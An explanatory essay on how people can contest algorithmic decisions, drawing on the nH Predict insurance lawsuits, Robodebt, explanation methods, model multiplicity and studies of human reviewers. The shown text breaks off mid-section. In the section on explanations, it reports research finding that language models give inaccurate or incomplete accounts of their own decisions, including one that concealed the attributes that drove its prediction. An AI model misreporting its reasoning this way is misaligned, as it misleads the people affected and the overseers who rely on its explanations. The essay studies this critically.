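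Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and then his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered. His estate and other customers sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors and required its staff to follow the algorithm's estimates or be fired. The newsletter reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, which is about five hours for a projected stay of 20 days.

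UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm decides anything. In its account, given in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 nurses, therapists and other care coordinators can approve care but not refuse it. They pass doubtful cases to one of roughly 122 doctors, who decide on Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. Sandeep Dadlani, who runs the company's data and technology division, put it more briefly to reporters in June: "We only approve using AI. We never deny using AI." (The Spokesman-Review's *UnitedHealth's $3 billion AI push has bots calling doctors* has the interview.)

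If this account is right, the 97% is not evidence against the algorithm. The inspector general's figures concern requests for admission in June 2024, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for those requests in May 2023. The lawsuit is mainly about stays that the insurer cut short, where the company's account leaves more room for doubt. It says coordinators use the tool to help set the dates for reviewing whether a patient still needs care. Suppose nH Predict estimates 17 days for a patient and the coordinator schedules a review for day 17. A doctor then makes the decision, but the algorithm's estimate has helped determine when the patient might lose her cover.

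HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that the 90% error rate social media posts attribute to nH Predict comes from the complaint, where it is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The reversals are good evidence about those 18 patients, but very weak evidence about the 9,980 who did not appeal.

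The plaintiffs also allege that when a patient wins an appeal, UnitedHealth soon issues another denial, so she has to start again. They say it pays any claim that reaches the late stages of appeal, so that no case completes the process and reaches court. If both allegations are true, a patient can win repeatedly without the insurer ever having to change how it decides. According to the court's *Memorandum Opinion Order* (2025), plaintiffs in a similar case against Humana, another naviHealth customer, also make the second allegation and add that the payments keep nH Predict from scrutiny.

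In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim found these allegations serious enough to let the plaintiffs sue without finishing their appeals. Judges assume at this stage that a complaint's facts are true, so he did not rule on whether UnitedHealth had done what the plaintiffs allege. He dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining contract dispute is over whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

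The case has moved slowly since. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), from March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors, but not the source code. It also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the algorithm in 2019. In September, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) again denied the plaintiffs' allegations. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and required the parties to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may slip, because the court's *Minute Entry* (2026) for 1 September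 gave the plaintiffs' experts more time and asked both sides to propose new deadlines. No court has yet decided whether nH Predict determines coverage.

### Counting the errors that nobody raises

The share of appeals that succeed can differ widely from the share of decisions that were wrong, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 patients' requests, 100 of them wrongly. Of the patients wrongly refused, 40% appeal. So do 5% of the other 900, because they have misread their policies or think an appeal is worth trying. The insurer receives 40 + 45 = 85 appeals. If its reviewers make no mistakes, they reverse 40 refusals, an overturn rate of 47%. But only 10% of all the refusals were wrong, and 60 of those 100 wrong refusals were never appealed.

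In general,

overturn rate = ea / (ea + (1 − e)b)

where e is the share of refusals that are wrong, a is the share of wrongly refused patients who appeal, and b is the share of rightly refused patients who do. The insurer knows the result on the left but none of the three quantities on the right. The same appeals could therefore come from a much worse insurer, whose patients appeal at the same rate whether or not they have a case:

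| | Careful insurer | Careless insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals per 1,000 | 100 | 470 |
| Wrongly refused patients who appeal | 40% | 8.5% |
| Rightly refused patients who appeal | 5% | 8.5% |
| Appeals that are right | 40 | 40 |
| Appeals that are mistaken | 45 | 45 |
| Overturn rate | 47% | 47% |
| Errors that nobody raises | 60 | 430 |

Both insurers receive 85 appeals and reverse 40. A manager who sees only the appeals cannot tell which of the two she works for. To find out, she has to check some of the 915 refusals that nobody appealed. If someone rechecks 100 of them, chosen at random, she can expect to find about seven errors at the careful insurer and 47 at the careless one. That so small an audit can distinguish them is a good reason to have audits as well as appeals.

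Suppose that half of the 85 appeals to the careful insurer are angry or tearful, and that an officer dismisses them as emotional. If upset patients are right as often as calm ones, she dismisses 20 good appeals, and the number of uncorrected errors rises from 60 to 80. The insurer avoids 42 or 43 reviews, which saves it about $8,500 at $200 each. KFF gives $16,000 as the average Medicare payment for a nursing facility stay, so if every request was for such a stay, the 20 patients lose care worth $320,000.

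The insurer keeps that $320,000, so the officer's practice would look like a success in its accounts. Its appeal statistics would also improve if it recorded the appeals she ignored as upheld denials, because its overturn rate would drop from 47% to 24% (20 of 85).

### Why people accept a refusal from an AI system

Most people who don't appeal have ordinary reasons, such as illness, paperwork or not knowing that they can. In 2022, patients in traditional Medicare, which the government runs, appealed only 6.4% of prior authorisation denials, so low appeal rates are not unique to private insurers or their algorithms. Some experiments suggest that AI could also discourage appeals, because people expect a system without feelings to have treated them fairly.

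*For me or against me?*, by Chao and Choi, reports six experiments, with 2,794 participants according to its abstract. Participants imagined having a dispute at work. In some versions a colleague had taken credit for their work, in others they had caused an accident, and a bonus or promotion was at stake. Either a human manager or an AI system then decided for or against them. Participants who won thought the decision was fair whoever made it. Those who lost thought it was fairer, and were more willing to accept it, if the AI made it. Chao and Choi explain this by the losers' belief that AI is less emotional and so more impartial, which is the dispassion claim.

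The effect disappeared when Chao and Choi reminded participants that algorithms often reproduce human biases, so people don't seem to hold the belief very firmly. They conclude that with AI "the primary risk is not rebellion, but resignation", and they warn companies against using AI to make unfair decisions easier to accept.

An imagined bonus is a weak substitute for a real one, and most of the experiments measured attitudes rather than behaviour. Someone who cannot safely leave hospital without nursing care may appeal however fair she thinks the computer is. But the effect would not have to be large to matter. If it halved both appeal rates at the careful insurer, from 40% to 20% and from 5% to 2.5%, then 80 errors would go unraised instead of 60, and the overturn rate would still be 47%. The officer did the same damage by ignoring half the appeals, but in this case nobody at the insurer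 would have done anything wrong.

In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making*, Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza (2026) asked 100 people to rate how a typical person or an AI makes decisions, from 1 (feeling) to 9 (reason). The average was 8.35 for AI and 4.33 for a person. A single scale forces people to trade reason off against feeling, so in a second study 101 participants rated the two separately. They still thought AI relied much more on reason and people somewhat more on feeling.

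In a third study, participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the split. A player who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers far below half because they find them insulting. Participants who thought they were playing against an AI behaved more like the player who cares only about money. Rejecting a low offer is a kind of protest, so this fits with Chao and Choi's results. But a player who rejects an offer is certain to lose money, whereas a patient who appeals may get her treatment, so a purely rational patient with a good case would appeal more often.

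Other findings go against the idea that people trust AI to be fair. The patients in Lobel's examples gave up better care to have a human decide. People can also judge an AI more harshly than a human expert when its decisions are inconsistent, because they expected it to be consistent. *Thumbs Up or Down* reports eleven studies of how consumers react to decisions such as those on applications. People were less pleased when an algorithm accepted them than when a human did, but the difference was smaller for rejections.

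These results conflict only in part. In both sets of experiments, AI compared better with humans when the news was bad than when it was good. The results differ on whether people actually prefer to hear bad news from an AI, which is what matters for appeals. Chao and Choi's experiments suggest that automation would discourage some challenges, while *Thumbs Up or Down* gives no reason to expect fewer. A company could test this on its own customers by telling a random half of those it refuses that an AI system made the decision (provided this is true for all of them) and comparing how many in each half appeal.

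### Robodebt

Winning an appeal may change nothing for anyone else. This happened on a large scale in Australia between 2015 and 2019, when the government used a computer program to recover welfare payments under a scheme that Australians called Robodebt. The program contained no AI, and its central calculation was a division.

The tax office knew roughly what each person had earned in a year. The program spread those earnings evenly over the period of employment on record, often the whole year, and compared the fortnightly average with the earnings the person had reported to the welfare agency. If the average was higher, it treated the difference as hidden income. But the law based each payment on what someone had actually earned in that fortnight, and many people on benefits work irregularly.

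A hypothetical casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claims a benefit. She earns 13 × 2,000 = A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. She truthfully reported zero in the 13 fortnights when she claimed, but the program counts A$1,000 as unreported income in each of them. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200, she appears to have received A$400 too much each time, and the agency sends her a bill for A$5,200 that she does not owe. Holm's lender made the opposite mistake by using one month's income instead of averaging twelve.

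Before Robodebt, agency staff who noticed such a mismatch often asked the employer for payslips. The new scheme left the person to find them herself, sometimes for jobs she had held years earlier. If she could not find them, or never saw the letter, the agency used the average.

People began to challenge their debts, and some won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that an average could not establish what someone had earned in a particular fortnight, and that the agency had to prove the debt. He decided further cases the same way that year. His reasoning applied to all of the hundreds of thousands of debts that rested on averaging alone.

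The scheme ran for another two years and eight months. Decisions at Carney's level of the tribunal bound the agency only in the case concerned, and the tribunal did not publish them, so other people with the same kind of debt could not learn that the argument worked. The government could have appealed to a higher level, which does publish its decisions, but it did not, and losing meant recalculating only one debt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and criticised the way the scheme treated people, but did not resolve whether it was legal. Lawyers at the social services department had already advised officials in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law.

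Challenging the debts in court was difficult. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the agency recalculated her debt as zero, which left the judge with little to decide. Another woman, Deanna Amato, continued her case after the agency had dropped most of her debt, because it had also seized her tax refund and she wanted interest on the money. The government conceded in November 2019, and the Federal Court declared that her debt had no valid basis. By then the government had announced that it would stop raising debts from averages alone.

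In June 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement over Robodebt and found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.73 billion from some 433,000 people. It had collected A$751 million of this from about 381,000 of them, or roughly A$2,000 each, which is too little for most people to hire a lawyer over. The government repaid the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in place of interest. A royal commission reported in 2023 that Robodebt had been "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Its witnesses included the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts. The class action was reopened because of the commission's evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

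Carney's rulings corrected the debts in front of him, so the right to appeal worked for those people. But there was no duty to check whether the same error had produced other debts. The need for that check depends heavily on the kind of error an appeal finds. If Holm's lender deletes a car loan that she has paid off, it may have no other file to correct. But if an agency loses because its formula is unlawful, the same flaw affects every case in which it used the formula, and it can find those cases by searching its own database. The agency behind Robodebt could have run that search in March 2017.

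The settlements that the plaintiffs allege in the UnitedHealth and Humana cases would have a similar effect, because when an insurer pays before the last stage, there is no ruling for others to rely on. Group actions are one way around this, as they were for the sub-postmasters in the Horizon case. In October, customers of Cigna, another large insurer, asked a California court to approve a class of 3 million people whose claims they say an automated tool unlawfully denied. They argue that a class action is the only realistic way to handle the case, Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*.

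## What a challenger needs to be told

Many people never challenge a wrong decision because they cannot see what is wrong with it. If Holm writes only that her refusal is unfair, a loan officer can dismiss the letter as disappointment. But if she can show that the lender's own method would have approved her on the correct facts, the officer must either accept her objection or doubt the method, and her tone no longer matters much. The explanations organisations usually give rarely contain enough information for an applicant to show this.

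### Two common kinds of explanation

A counterfactual explanation describes a difference in the applicant's data that would have changed the decision, such as "with $5,000 more in income, you would have been approved". To find one, a program alters entries in the applicant's file, runs each altered version through the model, and picks an approved version that differs as little as possible from the original.

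A factor-based explanation lists the factors that most affected the decision. One popular method, LIME, makes many slightly different copies of the file, has the model score each one, and fits a simple weighted sum to the scores. If the weight on missed payments is −0.04, one more missed payment lowers the score by about 0.04 for applicants similar to Holm.

Both kinds assume the file is correct, so they are more useful for seeking recourse than for contesting a decision. Neither is designed to reveal that Holm's recorded debts include a car loan she has paid off.

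A refusal usually has many true counterfactuals. Holm's score might rise from 0.73 to 0.81 with $5,000 more in income, to 0.82 without the missed payments, and to 0.84 without the $6,000 debt. The lender can choose which to tell her. Huang and Grote borrow the term "explanation hacking" for choosing the one that suits the decision-maker.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) points out that an accurate explanation can still give no recourse when several reasons would each have led to a refusal. If a lender refuses anyone with high debts and anyone with two recent missed payments, an applicant with both problems can fix either one and still be refused. To contest the refusal successfully, she would likewise have to defeat both reasons.

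Explanations that language models write about their own decisions may also be false. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models predict whether a person of a given age and education earned over $50,000, and then name a change that would reverse the prediction. They gave the altered case back to the model in a new conversation. The change worked 97% of the time on average, but it was often much larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the success rate fell to 36%. An applicant who raised their income by exactly the amount a model suggested could still be refused again. Newer models may do better, but the more capable of the seven had no clear advantage.

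A model's explanation may also omit factors that affected its decision. In an example from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person had a high income and cited their occupation. The prediction reversed when the researchers changed the person's race and marital status, which the explanation had not mentioned. The paper argues that models' explanations generally help predict their behaviour, but presents this one as highly misleading. Someone who receives an explanation cannot tell whether it is misleading unless somebody reruns the case with some details changed.

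### Misjudging the person and misjudging the data

Holm's lender approves an applicant if p̂(x̃), the model's estimate from the recorded information, is above the threshold τ. Freiesleben and colleagues compare this actual decision with two ideal ones:

right about the person: d* = y

right about the data: d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

Here y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not, x is the correct information about her, and p(x) is the true probability that an applicant with information x would repay. A decision is *normatively contestable* if it differs from d*, and *epistemically contestable* if it differs from d(x).

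A refusal can fail one test and pass the other. A lender that correctly refuses everyone with a 75% chance of repaying still misjudges those who would have repaid. If it refuses someone with an 84% chance, it misjudges his data, even if he would have defaulted.

A challenge is stronger if it shows that the decision misjudged the person, but a loan applicant can hardly prove that she would have repaid, so most borrowers have to contest the data instead. A student whose work a program flags for cheating is in a better position, because the dispute is about the past, and her drafts may show whether she cheated.

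### An error somewhere nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues then ask whether standard explanations can prove that a decision was based on a misjudgment of the data. They trained a model on an old set of 1,000 German credit records and found a rejected applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344. The model would have approved her if she had asked for 1,382. She would surely object that asking for 38 more should not change the decision, especially not in her favor.

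She would be right that the model has gone wrong, but that does not mean it should have approved her. The paper gives a simple counterexample with a threshold of 0.50. Adapted slightly, it looks like this:

| | True probability of repaying | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Someone very similar | 0.26 | 0.52 | Approve | Refuse |

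The applicant and her counterfactual should get the same decision, so one of the two decisions is wrong. Here the wrong one is the approval, so the counterfactual proves an error in a case similar to hers, but her own refusal stands.

Factor-based explanations prove even less. For the same German applicant, LIME gave the size of the loan a positive weight, so asking for more raised her score. If larger loans are riskier, the model's estimates must be inaccurate for some applicants similar to her. But an inaccurate estimate can still fall on the right side of the threshold, so the decisions on all of those applicants could still be correct. Most models make some errors, and this one was unusually poor, classifying about 68% of test cases correctly when approving everyone would have been correct in about 70%.

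These results concern errors of estimation. An applicant who learns that she would have been approved if she were white has a different complaint, which doesn't depend on her true probability of repaying. Huang and Grote think such a counterfactual may be enough by itself to contest a decision, even if a smaller change to some other entry would also have reversed it. But the relevant counterfactual can be hard to find. A model might still reject an applicant if she were white or if she were a man, and approve her only if she were a white man. With five protected characteristics, there are 31 combinations to test, even if each has only one alternative.

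### Equally good models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they think warrant reversing a decision. The first is disagreement among equally good models. Developers make many partly arbitrary choices, such as the random number that starts the training. A lender could train 100 models in the same way, find that their accuracy rates are similar, and still get different answers about one applicant.

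Ines Marek's file is accurate, and her score of 0.78 is just under the threshold. Suppose 60 of the 100 models refuse her and 40 approve her. If her data warrant approval, 60 models are wrong, and if they warrant refusal, 40 are. Either way,

chance that a randomly chosen model misjudges her data ≥ the smaller of the two shares = 40%.

The lender has no reason to prefer the model it installed, so it can hardly claim to be confident about Marek. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) quotes the term "crisis of justifiability" for this problem.

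But the 40% is not the chance that Marek's refusal was wrong. If her data warrant refusal, the 40 models that approve her are wrong and the lender's model is right. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) points out that disagreement between models shows a prediction could have been different, not that it is incorrect. So disagreement is a good reason to review Marek's case, but a weaker reason to approve her than Freiesleben and colleagues suggest. Agreement also proves little if the file is wrong. All 100 models might refuse Holm because the file lists a false debt.

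Close splits may also be uncommon. Singh and Castillo studied the system that prisons in Catalonia use to estimate whether someone will return to prison (*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, 2026). They built 78 similarly accurate models and tested them on people released in 2019. All 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of these people, and the predictions of two models picked at random matched 91% of the time. Most of the differences were for people close to the threshold.

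Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest of the 78 risk scores, which they call a "built-in appeal" because nobody has to file it. This policy wrongly flagged 28% of the people who did not return to prison, compared with 43% for single models of the same type, but it missed 31% of those who did return, compared with 17%. They justify the trade-off by the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Lenders have no such principle, and a lender that always used an applicant's best score would make many loans that lose money. It could instead average the scores or correct the models. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes an algorithm by Roth and Tolbert that adjusts two conflicting models until they nearly agree, which in theory can only make them more accurate.

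How much this matters depends on how the organisation uses the score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Two similarly accurate models rated each applicant from 1 to 10 and disagreed about more than 70% of them. Admissions officers saw one of the two ratings, chosen at random, along with the rest of the application. Seeing the more favourable rating made no meaningful difference to an applicant's chance of admission. Marek's lender looks only at the score, so the choice of model could decide the outcome of her case.

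### A wrong fact in the file

The second kind of evidence is a wrong entry that changes the result. Holm's score was 0.73 with the car loan on her file and would be 0.84 without it. If she proves that she repaid the loan, the lender cannot defend the refusal without questioning the model it relies on. This is the strongest of the three kinds because the challenger needs only the correct entry and a second run of the model, not a theory of how the model works.

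A challenger has to know what the entry says, though. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has miscalculated her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual explanation would expose the mistake if it happened to be about the ratio. If the bank told her that she needed a ratio below 40%, she might work out that hers is 35%, but if it told her that she needed a larger deposit, she wouldn't find the error. The bank could avoid leaving this to chance by showing her the file and asking whether it is correct.

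### A fact the file left out

The third kind is a neglected fact that overrides the rest. Suppose correcting the debt had raised Holm's score only to 0.78, so she had to base her challenge on her broken hip. Of 1,000 applicants with her corrected file, 780 would repay. Suppose also that 100 of them, like Holm, missed payments because of an injury that has since healed, and that 92 of those 100 would repay. Her probability of repaying is then 0.92, so the lender should approve her even though the estimate of 0.78 was right for the whole group.

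Freiesleben and colleagues base this on the principle that people should use all the evidence they have. They offer a proof that more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, if the estimates are accurate. The proof holds for a threshold of 0.50, but not for a lender that requires a 0.80 chance of repayment. Suppose 1,000 applicants each have a 0.85 chance of repaying. The lender approves them all and makes 150 mistakes. A new fact then divides them into 500 with a 0.95 chance and 500 with a 0.75 chance, so the lender refuses the second group. It now makes 400 mistakes, by approving 25 people who default and refusing 375 who would have repaid. But if it loses $80 on each default and forgoes $20 on each good borrower it refuses, its mistakes cost $9,500 instead of $12,000. More evidence therefore serves the lender's goals, which is enough to oblige it to consider Holm's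 hip, but it can lead to more mistakes about applicants.

Holm has to explain how much the injury changes her chances, but she has no data on other borrowers. The lender may have none either, because it never asked about injuries on its form.

People can at least learn from an explanation which neglected fact to mention. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, but wouldn't if he weren't vegan. Vegans often get too little iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much. Once he knows that his diet drove the prediction, he can argue that the usual pattern doesn't apply to him, but only if he also knows a fair amount about iron.

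### Enough to start a review

Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. Their standard for that information is lower than that of Freiesleben and colleagues. Information meets their *triggering standard* if it shows a serious possibility of error, so that somebody should review the case. It meets the *overturn standard* only if it is enough to reverse the decision. Much of the apparent conflict between the two papers comes from this difference. The German applicant's extra 38 cannot overturn her refusal, but a lender that saw it should want to review her case.

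| What the applicant can show | Enough to start a review? | Enough to reverse the refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Her debts weighed most | No | No |
| $5,000 more in income would have changed the result | No | No |
| Asking for slightly more would have changed the result | Yes | No |
| A different race would have changed the result | Yes | Probably, if the law forbids using race |
| 40 of 100 equally good models approve her | Yes | Disputed |
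| The recorded debt is false | Yes | Yes, if the corrected score is above 0.80 |
| An injury explains the missed payments | Yes | Yes, if similar borrowers repay often enough |

The triggering standard suits applicants better because the organisation holds most of the evidence that would settle the matter. It leads to more reviews, but with the reviewer imagined earlier, reviews do more good than harm once more than one challenge in nine is justified. The bar for triggering a review can therefore be fairly low.

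### Letting people query the system

Instead of waiting for the organisation to pick an explanation, an applicant could test the system herself. All three papers propose some version of this:

| Proposal | What the lender would have to provide |
|---|---|
| Freiesleben and colleagues | The recorded facts, trials with a limited set of other entries, the extent of disagreement among equally good models, and a way to submit new facts |
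| Huang and Grote | A limited number of queries that the applicant chooses, general information about the model, and a case worker to help her |
| Stewart | A test version of the model that made the decision, which returns a score, its margin of error and a percentile rank |

Stewart's proposal is the most detailed. A person would have 30 days after an adverse decision to ask for access, without filing a lawsuit, and could make 50 queries. In his example, a hiring program scores Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, at 0.42 when she needs 0.60. Her score is 0.71 when she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and 0.58 when she uses the name Michael Gordon.

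Any of four results would give her grounds for an appeal:

- a change that should be irrelevant turns a rejection into an acceptance
- it moves her by more than 15 percentile points
- it moves her by more than 5 points when she is already close to the threshold
- at least three changes fit a known pattern of discrimination

The employer would then have to justify the difference. This is again a triggering standard, and people will disagree about which changes should be irrelevant. For example, Maria also gains 0.27 by replacing some older programming technologies on her CV with newer ones. Stewart treats this as a change of wording, but an employer could fairly say that the newer technologies require different skills.

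Organisations will object that queries expose trade secrets. Stewart replies that an applicant sees only how the system behaves, and that 50 queries cannot map a complicated model. They can map a simple one. The system that Catalan prisons use now is a logistic regression with 43 inputs, which has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w₄₃x₄₃.

The formula has 44 unknown numbers, so anyone who could choose the inputs freely and see exact scores could work out all of it from 44 well-chosen queries. The lender could prevent this by rounding the scores or by returning only "approve" or "refuse". Someone challenging a wrong fact needs only one such answer. Holm needs to know what the result would be without the car loan, and the weights wouldn't help her. If a dispute depends on the weights, a court can examine them in private, as the Dun & Bradstreet ruling allows in the EU.

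The other objection is that people could use what they learn to game the system. Anyone who knows which phrases raise a score in a hiring program can add them to a CV, though an applicant who has to prove her income with bank statements gains no such advantage from knowing that income counts. Huang and Grote add that privileged people are better placed to exploit such knowledge. Stewart points out that American civil rights groups have sent matched pairs of applicants to landlords since 1968 without the gaming that critics feared. For fraud detection, where the people asking may be the fraudsters, he would let only licensed representatives run the tests. Companies could also cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one, so he wants regulators to make unannounced checks.

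### Whether better information leads to better appeals

Stewart also collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. In the disputes that had ended, challengers who obtained evidence about the system won 101 of 109, and those without it won 1 of 11. Among those with evidence, the quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference to whether they won. Four challengers got a detailed explanation but no evidence, and all four lost.

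Stewart does not claim that evidence caused the wins, and there are good reasons for caution. Challengers with strong cases are more likely to obtain evidence. One researcher did all the coding, and some of the counts differ between tables. In borderline cases, he counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim, which partly depends on how good their case was. At least three of the losing cases without evidence were drivers' claims against Uber or Lyft that failed because of arbitration clauses, so more information about the software would not have changed the result.

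A lender could get a better answer by randomly varying what it sends to the people it refuses. Imagine three groups of 1,000, each with 100 wrong refusals, and these results:

| Sent with the refusal | Wrongly refused people who appeal | Rightly refused people who appeal | Share of appeals that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reasons | 40 | 45 | 47% |
| Main reasons and the recorded facts | 65 | 30 | 68% |
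| The same, plus 50 queries | 70 | 65 | 52% |

Here, with the recorded facts, more people with a case appeal and fewer people without one do. The queries add five justified appeals and 35 mistaken ones. At $30 a review, the 40 extra reviews cost $1,200, or $240 for each additional error found. A lender that looked only at the share of appeals that were justified would drop the queries, even though they uncover the most errors.

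To fill in the second column, independent auditors would have to check a random sample of refusals in each group, including those that nobody appealed. That check could reveal false debts and misapplied rules, but to find wrong predictions, the lender would have to lend to a few of the people it had refused and see who repaid. The lender should also compare the results by applicants' education and income, because if only confident people query their refusals, everyone else's errors will stay on file.

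## Whether human reviewers correct machine errors

Even if Holm proves that she repaid the car loan, someone at the lender has to accept the proof and change the decision. Most proposals for a right to contest give this job to a human reviewer. Sceptics reply that people who check a computer's work tend to agree with it, and are often wrong when they disagree.

### The case against relying on reviewers

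In *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, a Psyche article for general readers, Huq writes that adding human review to even a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. He credits this finding to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954. But Meehl compared clinicians' judgement with statistical tools, and did not test clinicians who were investigating a patient's complaint about a result.

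Huq's main example is MiDAS, a system that Michigan introduced in 2013 to handle unemployment claims. By 2015 it had flagged 40,195 claims as fraudulent, about 85% of them wrongly. When staff worked with the system, about 44% of the fraud findings were false. That is roughly half the system's error rate, although the staff may have handled different claims, and it is still terrible for accusations of fraud. Huq considers it not much better than flipping a coin, but that comparison is misleading. If 5% of claimants commit fraud, an official who accuses people at random will be wrong 95% of the time.

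He also points out that people appeal only against errors that hurt them. When the pandemic cancelled school exams in 2020, exam boards predicted grades instead. If the predictions favoured wealthy schools, pupils with inflated grades had no reason to complain, so appeals could not remove their advantage.

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi dispute the "Better Together Argument" that people and machines decide better jointly than people do alone. Policies meant to combine the consistency of machines with the flexibility of people rarely settle which should prevail. An official who departs from a machine's output may have to justify the decision at length, while one who accepts it does not. Warnings may not help. In an experiment they cite, researchers gave participants the cautions that Wisconsin's Supreme Court requires for COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending,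 and found no significant effect on their decisions.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. A loan officer makes an error of commission if she refuses Holm because the system wrongly recommends refusal, and an error of omission if she overlooks the false debt because the system didn't flag it.

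*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) applied this research to the law. A 2021 version of the article surveyed 40 policies that prescribe human oversight and concluded that people cannot do what the policies require. Green adds that human oversight lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility. A software company can blame the official who approved a bad result, and the agency can cite that approval as proof that it took care. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and then to submit both to democratic review. His article appeared before most of the field evidence below.

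### Judges and caseworkers who can overrule a score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in an American city who saw a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant. According to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of recommendations to detain high-risk ones. But 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. For every 1,000 defendants released, the judges' choices led to about 24 more cases of misconduct than the algorithm's would have.

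The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. In a survey, they put more weight on facts the algorithm did not consider, such as drug use and whether the defendant could pay bail, while the weaker judges seemed to put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also released fewer people after hearing an unrelated case in which police had arrested someone on pretrial release for a serious violent felony. Kahneman and his co-authors call this occasion noise. The study covered only 62 judges, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note in *Man and Machine*, so about six beat the algorithm.

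*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that was more favourable to human judgement. The trial randomly varied whether the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk tool, in 1,891 bail hearings. Decisions matched the recommendation 70% of the time when the judge had not seen it and 75.5% when the judge had. Seeing it made no significant difference to accuracy. The tool alone tended to do worse than the judge, because it would have required cash bail from more people who would not have missed court or offended. However, the trial evaluated only one judge.

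The most encouraging result comes from a child protection trial (N = 4,681) that Grimon and Mills (2025) report in *Better Together?*. Teams of about five social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. Children in that group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The workers still used their own judgment, and their notes suggest that having the score led them to focus on what had changed in a family, which the algorithm could not assess. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score did better than the score would have done alone, but they had to model this comparison because no family received a purely automated decision.

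Lee and colleagues review other studies with equally mixed results. Child-abuse hotline workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went to investigation, and workers reduced that gap to 9%. But in Kentucky, judges were more likely to override the recommended bail terms and impose harsher ones on Black defendants than on comparable white defendants.

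Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on courts, and they find no sign that judges over-rely on them. In court, there is therefore better evidence of judges wrongly overriding scores than of judges deferring to them too much. But judges may not over-rely on the scores partly because the scores are poor. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges who respond less to less accurate recommendations, and calculates that the bail tool it examined was right only about 54% of the time. Judges who ignore such an inaccurate score might still defer to a system that is usually right.

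### People who check a language model

People who work with language models show both faults at once. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers 45 difficult questions about American food benefits. Some worked alone, and others saw chatbot suggestions whose accuracy the researchers controlled:

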